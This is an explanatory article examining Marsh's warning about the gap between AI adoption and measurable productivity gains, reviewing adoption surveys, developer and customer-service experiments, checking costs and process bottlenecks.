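# Marsh's warning that the AI productivity gap is the defining business risk of 2027

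## What Marsh said and what is known about the statement

The AI productivity gap is the difference between how widely firms use artificial intelligence and how much measurable gain in output or profit they get from it. On 24 November 2026, the trade magazine *Insurance Business* reported that Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker and a big consultancy, sees this gap as the defining business risk of 2027. *Marsh flags AI productivity gap as 2027's defining business risk* (Rosanes, 2026) describes three parts of the warning: more firms are adopting AI, a measurable gain "remains elusive", and geopolitics is leaving firms less time to find one.

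Later the same day the magazine ran a slightly different version for Asia-Pacific readers by the same writer. *Marsh warns AI payoff gap, energy costs and geopolitics will squeeze* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to a limited impact on earnings and to inflation, driven by energy prices, that narrows insurers' options. A limited impact on earnings means that the gain shows up in the accounts but is small, whereas an elusive payoff could also be one that nobody has measured properly. A firm with small gains has to use AI better or spend less on it, while a firm with unmeasured gains may only need better bookkeeping.

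The headlines also differ in how they rank the risk. The American headline presents the gap as the top risk for business in general, while the Asia-Pacific headline lists it with energy costs and geopolitics as one of three pressures on insurers. If Marsh itself had ranked the gap above every other business risk, both headlines would probably have included that, though editors drop details for many reasons. Searches have not found the Marsh document behind the articles, so its title, authors, method and sample remain unknown, and "defining business risk" should be treated as the magazine's phrase until Marsh's own text confirms it.

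### Who Marsh is

The name "Marsh" can be confusing because until recently it meant the insurance broker, one of four businesses in the Marsh McLennan group. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Marsh (Marsh McLennan)*, lists the other three as Guy Carpenter, which arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers); Mercer, which advises on staff, benefits and investments; and Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy. The group has since taken the broker's name, according to Marsh's page for the January 2026 Davos meeting. Guy Carpenter has become Marsh Re and Mercer is becoming Marsh, while Oliver Wyman keeps its name. The group reports annual revenue of $27 billion, more than 95,000 staff and clients in 130 countries.

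A headline from late 2026 that begins "Marsh warns" could be based on work by insurance brokers, pension advisers, economists or strategy consultants. Mercer's workforce specialists mostly survey managers and employees, while its economists write forecasts for investors. A forecast and a survey of 10,000 people deserve different kinds of trust, and it is unclear from the magazine's headlines which one Marsh relied on.

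Two of its investor papers come near the subject. Marsh's *Themes and opportunities 2027* sets out six long-term trends, including AI, electrification and the splitting of trade into geopolitical blocs. It warns that investors have crowded into a few leading AI companies, which exposes portfolios to a sharp correction. Mercer's *Economic and market outlook 2026*, from a year earlier, named overinvestment in AI infrastructure as a risk and said that high share prices could hurt investors "if returns disappoint". Both papers address risks to people who own shares in AI, whereas the November warning is about firms that use AI. One risk can occur without the other. For example, a bank may get nothing from its chatbots while the chipmaker behind them prospers. The Asia-Pacific article's mixture of AI, energy and inflation does look more like an annual economic outlook than a staff survey, but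 there is no firmer evidence of a connection than that resemblance.

### What Marsh had said before

The closest wording published under Marsh's own name dates from April 2026. *Cyber risk tops the global people risk agenda*, Marsh's press release for the report *People Risk 2026*, says that organisations keep investing heavily in AI and that "the most significant threat may be" turning the money into "real productivity, innovation and performance gains". The report draws on an October and November 2025 survey of more than 4,500 human-resources and risk professionals in 26 markets.

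That sentence is much weaker than the November headline. It includes the word "may", and the respondents did not rank weak AI payoff first. They ranked "people risks", meaning dangers that arise from a firm's workforce, and put poor understanding of cyber threats first, followed by labour shortages, shortages of technology skills, and employees' money troubles. Reluctance about AI was also among the top risks, and 40 percent were concerned that their organisation was adopting AI without adequate training. These answers are consistent with firms buying AI and getting little from it, but they are evidence of what personnel and risk managers worry about. It would have been odd to ask about war or interest rates in the same survey, so the results don't show how the gap ranks against those.

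Mercer had covered similar ground in a larger survey, *Global Talent Trends 2026*, which nearly 12,000 executives, HR leaders, investors and employees answered in September and October 2025. Mercer's *Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage*, which published the results in February, reported that 51% of top executives in the 2026 edition thought their organisation well prepared to succeed in what Mercer calls the human-machine era, down from 65% in 2024. Confidence fell while spending rose, but the percentages alone don't show whether early projects had disappointed or executives had learned how much the technology could do and how far their firms had to go.

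Mercer's own explanation is that firms have not redesigned work, by which it means splitting a job into tasks, deciding which of them software should do, and building a new job from the rest. Mercer's *As Organizations Race to Adopt AI in 2026*, a January preview of the same survey, calls redesign the "critical missing element" for employers who struggle to get full value from AI. In the survey, 63% of top executives believed that redesigning work around AI and automation would bring the highest return of any people-related investment in 2026, compared with 46% of HR leaders, who would have to carry out much of the redesign. Only about a third of the executives felt that their workforce could combine human and machine abilities well. Among employees, 40% worried about losing their job to AI, up from 28% two years before. Employees with that fear have little reason to show their employer how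 much time AI saves them.

The explanation is plausible, but the 63% figure is only the share of executives who expect a return from redesigning jobs. To measure that return, Mercer would have to compare firms that redesigned jobs with similar firms that only bought the software, tracking output or profit in both. The press releases report no such comparison.

Perhaps more important, Mercer's *AI Readiness report* found that more than half of executives and managers lack a clear vision for AI with goals against which to measure success. A firm that set no goal and took no baseline will struggle to identify any payoff, whatever AI does for it. Part of the productivity gap could therefore reflect poor measurement, though how much is hard to determine. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by Oliver Wyman and the CBI, Britain's main employers' association, describes a similar "execution divide" between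 firms that redesign workflows and measure returns and firms still running pilots. If so, an average across all firms obscures the difference between these two groups.

The theme predates all of these surveys. In January 2024, the consultancy's think tank reported that over half of employees worldwide already used generative AI at work. Oliver Wyman's *Unprecedented Generative AI Use Does Not Guarantee Quick Productivity Gains* (2024) added that this had not necessarily brought higher productivity, "yet". Nearly three years later, the magazine's summary of Marsh's view contains the same two points, and the November report adds the deadline. The repetition may mean that the gap is stubborn, or that Marsh favours this message.

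The warning's deadline also has precedents. *Marsh Warns of Decision Paralysis Amid Geopolitical Shift* (2026) reports that Marsh cautioned in March that political upheaval could push companies into short-term thinking. A year earlier, Marsh's advice to insurers had stressed governance more than the payoff from AI. Mercer's *Investment considerations for insurers in 2026* called AI's potential upside significant but focused on gaps in the control of data, models whose accuracy drifts over time, and regulators who want decisions explained. That advice was about AI going wrong, while the warning for 2027 is about AI that works but earns little.

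### What Marsh has to sell

Marsh makes money from the problem it describes. At Davos the company, then called Marsh McLennan, told prospective clients that AI creates risks that need careful management to secure, among other things, "the right return on investment", and offered its own experience of AI as a guide. On another page, Mercer tells employers that firms get value from AI by redesigning work rather than by deploying more tools, and then offers guidance on redesigning work.

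Marsh's business interest in the warning grew in the week before it was issued. *Marsh's Oliver Wyman to buy Synpulse in AI consulting push* (Cueto, 2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that Oliver Wyman would buy Synpulse, a technology consultancy, and expected to complete the purchase in early 2027. The deal combines Oliver Wyman's strategy advice with Synpulse's technical expertise for insurers, banks and wealth managers. Marsh will then have more consultants who can help insurers use AI, so it stands to gain if insurers come to think their present use falls short. Marsh also uses AI heavily itself. *Marsh looking to cut even more costs* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that AI was reshaping the company's back office.

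Marsh's commercial interest does not make the warning false, but it could distort some parts of it more than others. People with nothing to sell can measure whether AI use is rising and whether firms report gains. In February 2026, months before Marsh's warning, Digital Watch's *AI productivity gap reveals critical enterprise adoption challenges* used the phrase "AI productivity gap" for the results of a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of academic economists. About 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using AI, and nearly nine in ten had seen no significant effect on productivity or employment over three years. The existence of a gap therefore does not depend on Marsh's word, but the choice of this risk over others and the choice of remedy do, and those are also the parts that bring in business.

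Agreement from other advisers supports Marsh's warning less than it seems to, because they also have AI services or software to sell. Four days before the Marsh report, Lisay (2026), in *Soft market will punish carriers whose AI strategy stopped at cost-cutting*, covered outlooks by the consultancy West Monroe and the software company SAS, both of which held that insurers must show returns on AI in 2027. Insurers are under real financial pressure. They are in a soft market, a period in which prices fall because insurers have ample capital and compete for business. Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) puts the growth of dedicated reinsurance capital at 6% in 2026, while reinsurers' premiums had shrunk by 7% at mid-year. Insurers whose income per policy is falling will question any large expense more closely, including AI. That helps explain why the insurance press covers the subject so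 heavily, but the same pressure does not apply to a hospital or a carmaker.

Gallagher, a rival broker with much the same interests, is more optimistic. It says AI already brings positive returns in productivity and revenue, and that businesses expect a meaningful return on investment within two to three years. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that 63% of organisations in Gallagher's survey were actively measuring the return, and that the average estimate of the time needed to realise it was 28 months. On that estimate, money spent in January 2026 would pay off around May 2028. Firms would then have planned for a gap in 2027, and it would become dangerous only if something, such as lenders, shareholders, a competitor or an energy bill, kept them from waiting that long. The argument therefore depends heavily on the clause about geopolitics, which looks like an afterthought in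 the magazine's summary.

### From use to national productivity

The gap between AI adoption and the gain from it cannot be calculated by subtraction, because the two are measured in different units. Adoption is a share of firms or workers, and surveys count it in different ways, from any use at all to daily use. The gain is a change in output or money. If a million more people start asking a chatbot to tidy their emails, adoption jumps and the gain hardly changes, so the gap "widens" although nothing has gone wrong. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) compares the 80% in its title with the 37% of companies that see an effect in profit. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless, because the first figure is the share of employees who report a feeling and the second is the share of companies that report a result. *A striking finding this year is the gap* (Kelly,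 2026) quotes McKinsey, another consultancy, on a gap between "individual gains and enterprise impact". This description is more useful because it directs attention to what happens between the two.

In between, workers use AI, the use saves time, the saved time raises the firm's output, the output raises profit, and gains across many firms raise national productivity. A hypothetical insurer shows how much can be lost at each step. It employs 100 claims handlers, each working 40 hours a week and costing $80,000 a year. Sixty of them use an AI assistant, so a survey of the handlers would show 60% adoption. Each user saves two hours a week, for a total of 120 hours out of 4,000, or 3%. This is a task-level gain, meaning time saved or quality added on particular pieces of work.

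If there is a backlog of claims, the handlers can settle about 3% more, and labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises by the same amount. Without a backlog, they settle the same number of claims as before and spend the spare hours on longer checks, slower work or other duties, so output changes only if those duties produce something. The insurer can still gain by leaving three posts unfilled, which saves $240,000 a year.

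Suppose it does that, and the software and its supervision cost $150,000. Then $90,000 remains. Competition may force the insurer to give part of this to customers through lower premiums. Economists call the share of a cost saving that reaches customers pass-through. If pass-through is one half, the insurer keeps $45,000. If its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) is $20 million, AI has added about 0.2% to it. A chief financial officer could not distinguish that gain from the effect of one bad hailstorm, even though every handler who said in a survey that AI saves time was telling the truth.

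The last link differs from the others because national productivity does not depend on profit. If every insurer cut its costs and passed all the savings on to customers, no insurer would earn more, but the country would get the same insurance for fewer hours of work. Conversely, an insurer that uses AI to lure customers from a rival may raise its profit without increasing the economy's output. Statisticians also measure total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. It matters for AI because a country can raise output per hour just by buying many computers, and total factor productivity accounts for that added capital.

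Evidence about one link is therefore weak evidence about the next. A trial in which clerks finish letters faster does not refute Marsh, nor do flat profits show that AI is useless. The insurer's 60% would have been quite different if the survey had asked who used the assistant every day.

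## How many firms and workers use AI, and how much

Marsh's warning begins with rising AI adoption. 2026 estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter of American businesses to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide. Most of the difference comes from what the surveys count and who answers them.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey. The bureau asks whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, so a single use anywhere in the firm counts as a yes. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses a year and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks. The sample covers most private employers but leaves out farms, railways and a few other groups. Replying is voluntary, and the bureau adjusts the results so that states, industries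 and size groups with few replies are not underrepresented. AI is only one topic among the survey's 24 questions, so enthusiasm for it probably has little effect on which firms reply.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that, in the newest result, 25.0% of American establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. In computing and publishing, more than 60% use it. Firm size matters relatively little until firms are quite large. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged six successive survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four.

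Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, counts enterprises with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share was 20% in 2025, with 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. The most common application was analysing written text, at 11.8% of businesses, ahead of generating text or speech at 8.8%. The EU share was close to the American figure of about 18% at the end of 2025, though the EU figure leaves out the smallest firms.

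McKinsey's annual survey gives a much higher figure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents work for an organisation that regularly uses AI in at least one business function. These respondents are very different from the Census Bureau's, although "regular use" sounds like a stricter test. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June 2026, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a size very few businesses reach. Among the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, about 72% were executives or senior managers. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which corrects for the over-representation of some countries but not of large companies. The 89% therefore describes big, professionally managed organisations reasonably well, but is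 a poor guide to businesses in general.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that these records cover the businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample, 55.9% of which paid for an AI product that month. Payment records are less prone to recall error than survey answers. But Ramp's customers may be more willing than most businesses to buy new software, and the records leave out the use of free chatbots.

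### Surveys of workers

In August 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and its survey a year earlier had 23,068 respondents.

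A Northeastern University survey found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month in the summer of 2026 (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). The 20,275 respondents were online volunteers rather than a random sample. The 45% falls between Gallup's figures for use a few times a week and a few times a year, as it should if both surveys are roughly right. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of those whose education ended with high school.

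### Why the figures differ so much

A count of firms gives a small shop the same weight as a large manufacturer. If nine shops with five staff each don't use AI and one manufacturer with 500 staff does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the people work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

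Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 41% of employees told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI. Weighting the Census figure by employment cuts the gap between the two surveys from 23 percentage points to nine. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the Census survey largely leaves out government employees, and some because "integrated" is a looser term.

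The Census figure also depends on who answers the survey. If only one employee in fifty used AI in a given two-week period, and users were spread evenly, a firm of 250 employees would have a more than 99% chance of having at least one user. Yet only about 41% of firms that size or larger tell the Census Bureau they used it. Users cluster in certain industries, but probably not enough to explain the gap. More likely, whoever answers for the firm reports the tools it has bought or approved, and doesn't know about the clerk who asks a chatbot to check an email. The Census figure would then understate how many firms have someone who uses AI. It may still be the better guide to how many have made AI part of their operations, which is what matters to a company expecting a return.

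Senior executives report higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, is the four-country survey that Digital Watch covered. It found that about 70% of firms used AI, based on answers from nearly 6,000 executives. More than two-thirds of these executives regularly used AI themselves, so some may have counted their own use as the firm's.

Mixing these surveys can make a productivity gap appear where none exists, even though none of them is wrong. Comparing McKinsey's 89% adoption figure with national productivity statistics, for example, sets large organisations against a whole economy, including small businesses such as hairdressers. The same productivity record would look far less disappointing next to the 25% figure.

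### Breadth and depth

All the figures so far measure breadth, or how many firms and people use AI. Depth is how much of their work they use it for. If half of a firm's staff use AI for 2% of their hours, they use it for 1% of the firm's total hours. Even if they worked twice as fast during that time, the firm would get only about 1% more done, though a survey would correctly show that half its staff use AI.

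There are few measures of how much people use AI, and those available show low use. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives spend much of their time in meetings, so this figure may be a poor guide to how much programmers or claims handlers use AI.

For employees in general, Gallup's data on how often people use AI allow a rough estimate of the share of working hours that involve it, given some guesses about time. If daily users spend an hour a day with AI, people who use it a few times a week spend an hour a week, and occasional users spend an hour a month, then the August figures and a 40-hour week imply that employees use AI for about 2.5% of all working hours. Daily users would account for four-fifths of that. If every remaining employee took up AI for an hour a month, adoption would rise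 from 53% to 100%, but the share of hours would rise by only about 0.3 points. If daily users instead went from one hour a day to two, the share would rise by two points with no change in adoption. The guesses could easily be off by a factor of two, but heavy users would still matter much more to the total.

Lazer and colleagues found the same concentration when they asked workers how much time AI saved them. The 9% who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. But their errors would have to follow an unusual pattern to make evenly spread savings look this concentrated.

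Hours spent with AI are an imperfect measure of use, because tools differ in how much of a task they take over. A chatbot usually helps with one step, such as drafting a letter that the employee then checks and sends. An agent plans and carries out several steps with little supervision. An employee might spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then does a day's work, and a survey of time spent with AI would record ten minutes. As agents spread, such surveys will increasingly understate how much workers use AI.

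So far, people use AI mostly for lighter tasks. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that among American employees who use AI, 51% use it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, but only 16% for coding help and 16% for automating processes. In McKinsey's sample, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots, meaning that it had moved past pilots, and about 20% said the same of agents. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in one or more functions, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

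Deep use can also be expensive. AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and agents use a great many. Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. A firm can therefore give everyone a chatbot fairly cheaply but hesitate to pay for the heavier use that would change its output.

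### How fast use is growing

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses Census Bureau figures to trace the share of firms using AI from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Until then, the bureau had asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded, for instance, a chatbot used by an accounts department. In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Little more than a year later, the share is 25%, but about half of the increase from 10% came from the new question, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth in adoption.

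AI use has still grown quickly under the broader question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, an increase of 7.3 points, or about 42%, in eleven months. Under the older question, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated growth of 68% in the year to September 2025. Percentage growth may have slowed, as it usually does from a larger base, but the change of question prevents a firm comparison.

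The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison shows that the new form includes a note that the term used to be AI, but also replaces the examples, which now include marketing, coding and customer service. The newest figure of 25.0% probably comes from this version. Its small rise since early October could reflect the new examples as much as any change in what firms do, so it is poor evidence of a slowdown.

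In Eurostat's yearly series, the share of EU businesses using AI rose only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then jumped to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*. Most EU adopters had therefore used AI for less than two years when they answered the 2025 survey, which left them little time to reorganise.

Among American workers, frequent use of AI is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that in the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23% a few times a week or more, and 10% daily. A year later, the share using it at least a few times a year had grown by about a sixth, and the share using it daily by about 60%. Fewer workers have started using AI lately. The share with any use rose from 50% to 52% to 53% over the first three quarters of 2026, and the last increase is small enough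 to be sampling noise. McKinsey's figures follow a similar pattern. Regular use was already near its maximum and hardly moved, from 88% to 89%, but the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling the technology rose from 38% to 44%. Use of agents, however, was flat among smaller organisations.

Firms' own forecasts offer some guide to AI use in 2027. In 2023, businesses expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper summarised by TechInformed. By early 2025 their forecasts were about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The latest adoption figure is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. If the current forecast is accurate or slightly too low again, about 28% to 31% of American businesses will report using AI by the middle of 2027. The other seven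 in ten, most of them small, would have no productivity gap of their own to close, but they might compete with a firm that has closed one.

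## Why time saved on tasks may not raise a firm's output

Researchers have tested fairly well whether AI saves people time on particular tasks, and it usually does. They know much less about whether firms then produce more. People spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output and some on things that matter little. Some of the work moves to colleagues, and finishing a task faster doesn't raise output when another step in the process can't speed up.

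### What the experiments found

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could edit or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little. Resolving issues is close to what the company wants from its support staff, so this is better evidence about output than minutes saved. But the assistant ran on an early GPT model, so the result is dated.

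Early trials in programming had conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used a tool that suggests how to complete a line of code finished 26% more tasks, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in a smaller trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their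 time by 20%.

The slowdown finding is also out of date, because both the tools and the developers' skill with them have improved. The error in the developers' estimates may last longer, and it is a good reason to discount the time savings that workers report in surveys.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, and the range for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

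METR calls these figures very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

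A firm faces the same difficulty when it tries to measure its own gain from AI. It needs a group of employees who work without AI, but those who would lose most by joining that group are the most likely to refuse or to use AI anyway. This may partly explain why the payoff in Marsh's warning seems "elusive", particularly at firms where AI is most useful.

An experiment in August 2026 avoided some of these problems by having the employer switch off everyone's usual AI tools. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day trial at an Indian IT services firm that randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker Claude model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests graded their code. The public registration has no results yet. The researchers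 removed every task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt. That makes sense for a study of human skill, but it means the results will exclude the tasks on which AI would save an employer most.

### Checking and correcting

Someone usually has to check what an AI model writes, and checking can take up much of the time saved. If a claims handler needs 20 minutes to write a letter, but an AI model drafts it in one minute and the handler checks it in eight, a 95% saving on drafting becomes a 55% saving on the letter. If one draft in ten is so poor that the handler has to start again, the average time rises to 11 minutes and the saving falls to 45%, which is still large. But an expert who could write the letter in eight minutes would save no time if checking also took eight minutes, even if every draft were perfect.

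The expert's case resembles METR's first trial. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, said in remarks republished by Webull that developers had to "spend a lot of time cleaning up the resulting code". They knew their projects very well, so they worked quickly without AI, and they had much to correct when they used it because it lacked their knowledge of the projects. AI might have helped a newcomer to the same project.

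Better models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the time people spend checking their work, but that time may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared chatbots with agents on statistical programming. The agents eliminated almost all the obvious failures, such as a script that doesn't run, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong number.

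Suppose a chatbot makes ten obvious and ten silent errors in 100 scripts, while an agent makes no obvious errors and five silent ones. The agent makes three-quarters fewer errors, but a researcher who wants to find the remaining five still has to check all 100 scripts. Checking takes less work only when the researcher trusts the agent enough to look at just a sample, or when another program can test the answer.

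### Work that moves to colleagues

When one person saves time with AI, other people may have to check the work. If an analyst uses AI to write a 30-page report in an hour and four colleagues each spend an extra half-hour working out which parts are right, the colleagues lose two hours in total. If the analyst reports the time saved in a survey, the answer won't include those two hours.

Software again has the most data. Developers submit their changes as "pull requests", which a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 research review, describes records from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing their work, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than their output.

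Those growth rates may be less serious than they sound. If a developer writes code for 20 hours a week and AI saves a fifth of that, the team gains four hours. If reviewing that developer's work used to take a colleague one hour and now takes two, review time has risen by 100% while coding time has fallen by only 20%, but the team still saves three hours. Incidents are harder to dismiss, because a single failure in a live product can cost more than weeks of saved time are worth. The records also don't come from an experiment, and teams that adopted AI may have changed in other ways.

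Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomised trial from August 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In the trial, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 colleagues handled every chat themselves. When workers took over because the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as before. But workers often did poorly when the customer had already lost patience with the agent, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. The incentives probably didn't help, because Alibaba paid for these standard chats by volume, while pay for more difficult chats also depended on quality.

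Ratings for the chats open to the agent fell substantially. But the supervising workers gave more attention to their other chats, and service across all chats became faster with no material change in quality. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so it evidently thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Spare time that produces little

An hour that AI saves an employee, after checking, benefits the employer if the employee spends it on something useful or if the employer can pay for fewer hours. The most careful evidence on whether either happens comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records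 of pay and hours, and compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

Pay and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and they are also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rates as workplaces that did not. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour a week.

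Very little of that hour became leisure. About 85% of users said they put saved time into other job tasks, about 30% spent more of it on the same task, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks as a result, and across the sample about 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% also reported extra work because of them. The figure was 10% among teachers who had never used one, mostly because their students had used them.

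The study can't show whether Danish firms gained from the time saved, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022 and could not look at output. If hours stayed the same and people spent the saved time on useful work, output may have risen by 2% or 3% while pay stood still, and the employer would have kept the difference. The records do show that firms were not cutting their wage bills, so an employer could benefit only through more or better output. The study's most recent data are from December 2024, before agents came into wide use.

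In September 2026, two months before Marsh's warning about the productivity gap, Kate Brown, who leads Marsh's digital work on employee benefits, told a company panel that employees who use AI report being busier than before. According to Human Resources Director's *AI is making your workforce busier* (2026), AI lets people handle more work in parallel, so they get more done but their load doesn't shrink. The article gives no figures for this, and Marsh sells the employee benefits that Brown considers out of date. Warsaw Business Journal's *AI creating cognitive overload as workload increases* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that employers and employees both expect more once AI has made the work faster. It cites research involving 1,488 people in the United States.

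Brown's argument is consistent with the Danish finding that people spend saved time on more work, but it is harder to reconcile with the November warning. If people get more done, the firm should see some benefit, unless the extra work is worth much less than their previous work.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May offers some evidence that faster work may not produce an equal gain in value. It asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast and that the value of their work had risen 1.4 to 2 times. When a chart takes two minutes instead of an hour, people make charts that would not have been worth an hour's work. These figures are workers' own estimates, and METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest ones. Still, people who overestimate their speed probably also overestimate the value of their work,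 so the difference between the two answers may be more reliable than either.

### Bottlenecks

Even if AI output needed no checking and nobody wasted a minute, a firm would gain less than its fastest task suggests. Suppose that a process takes one day and AI speeds up a share *p* of it, making that share *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of a day, and the AI share now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

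overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. If a process takes a day and AI doubles the speed of 40% of it, the process then takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of a day, and the firm can do 25% more. If AI did that 40% instantly, the process would still take 0.6 of a day, so the gain can never exceed 67%. A firm that already has a fast model for that part of the work will get little from a faster one, and would do better to look for ways to speed up the other 60%.

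In an earlier trial at Alibaba, an AI assistant sped up one step of customer-service chats but barely shortened the chats overall. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired customer-service workers, about half of whom received the assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers with access identified the problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

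Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by only about 8%. Chats last so long largely because workers have to contact sellers or internal systems to get a solution approved, and the assistant did not help with that step. However, the formula misses the time that workers with the assistant saved by replying faster in the later stages of the chat, where it no longer made suggestions. They saved 5.7 seconds in total, compared with 3.2 seconds on the diagnosis.

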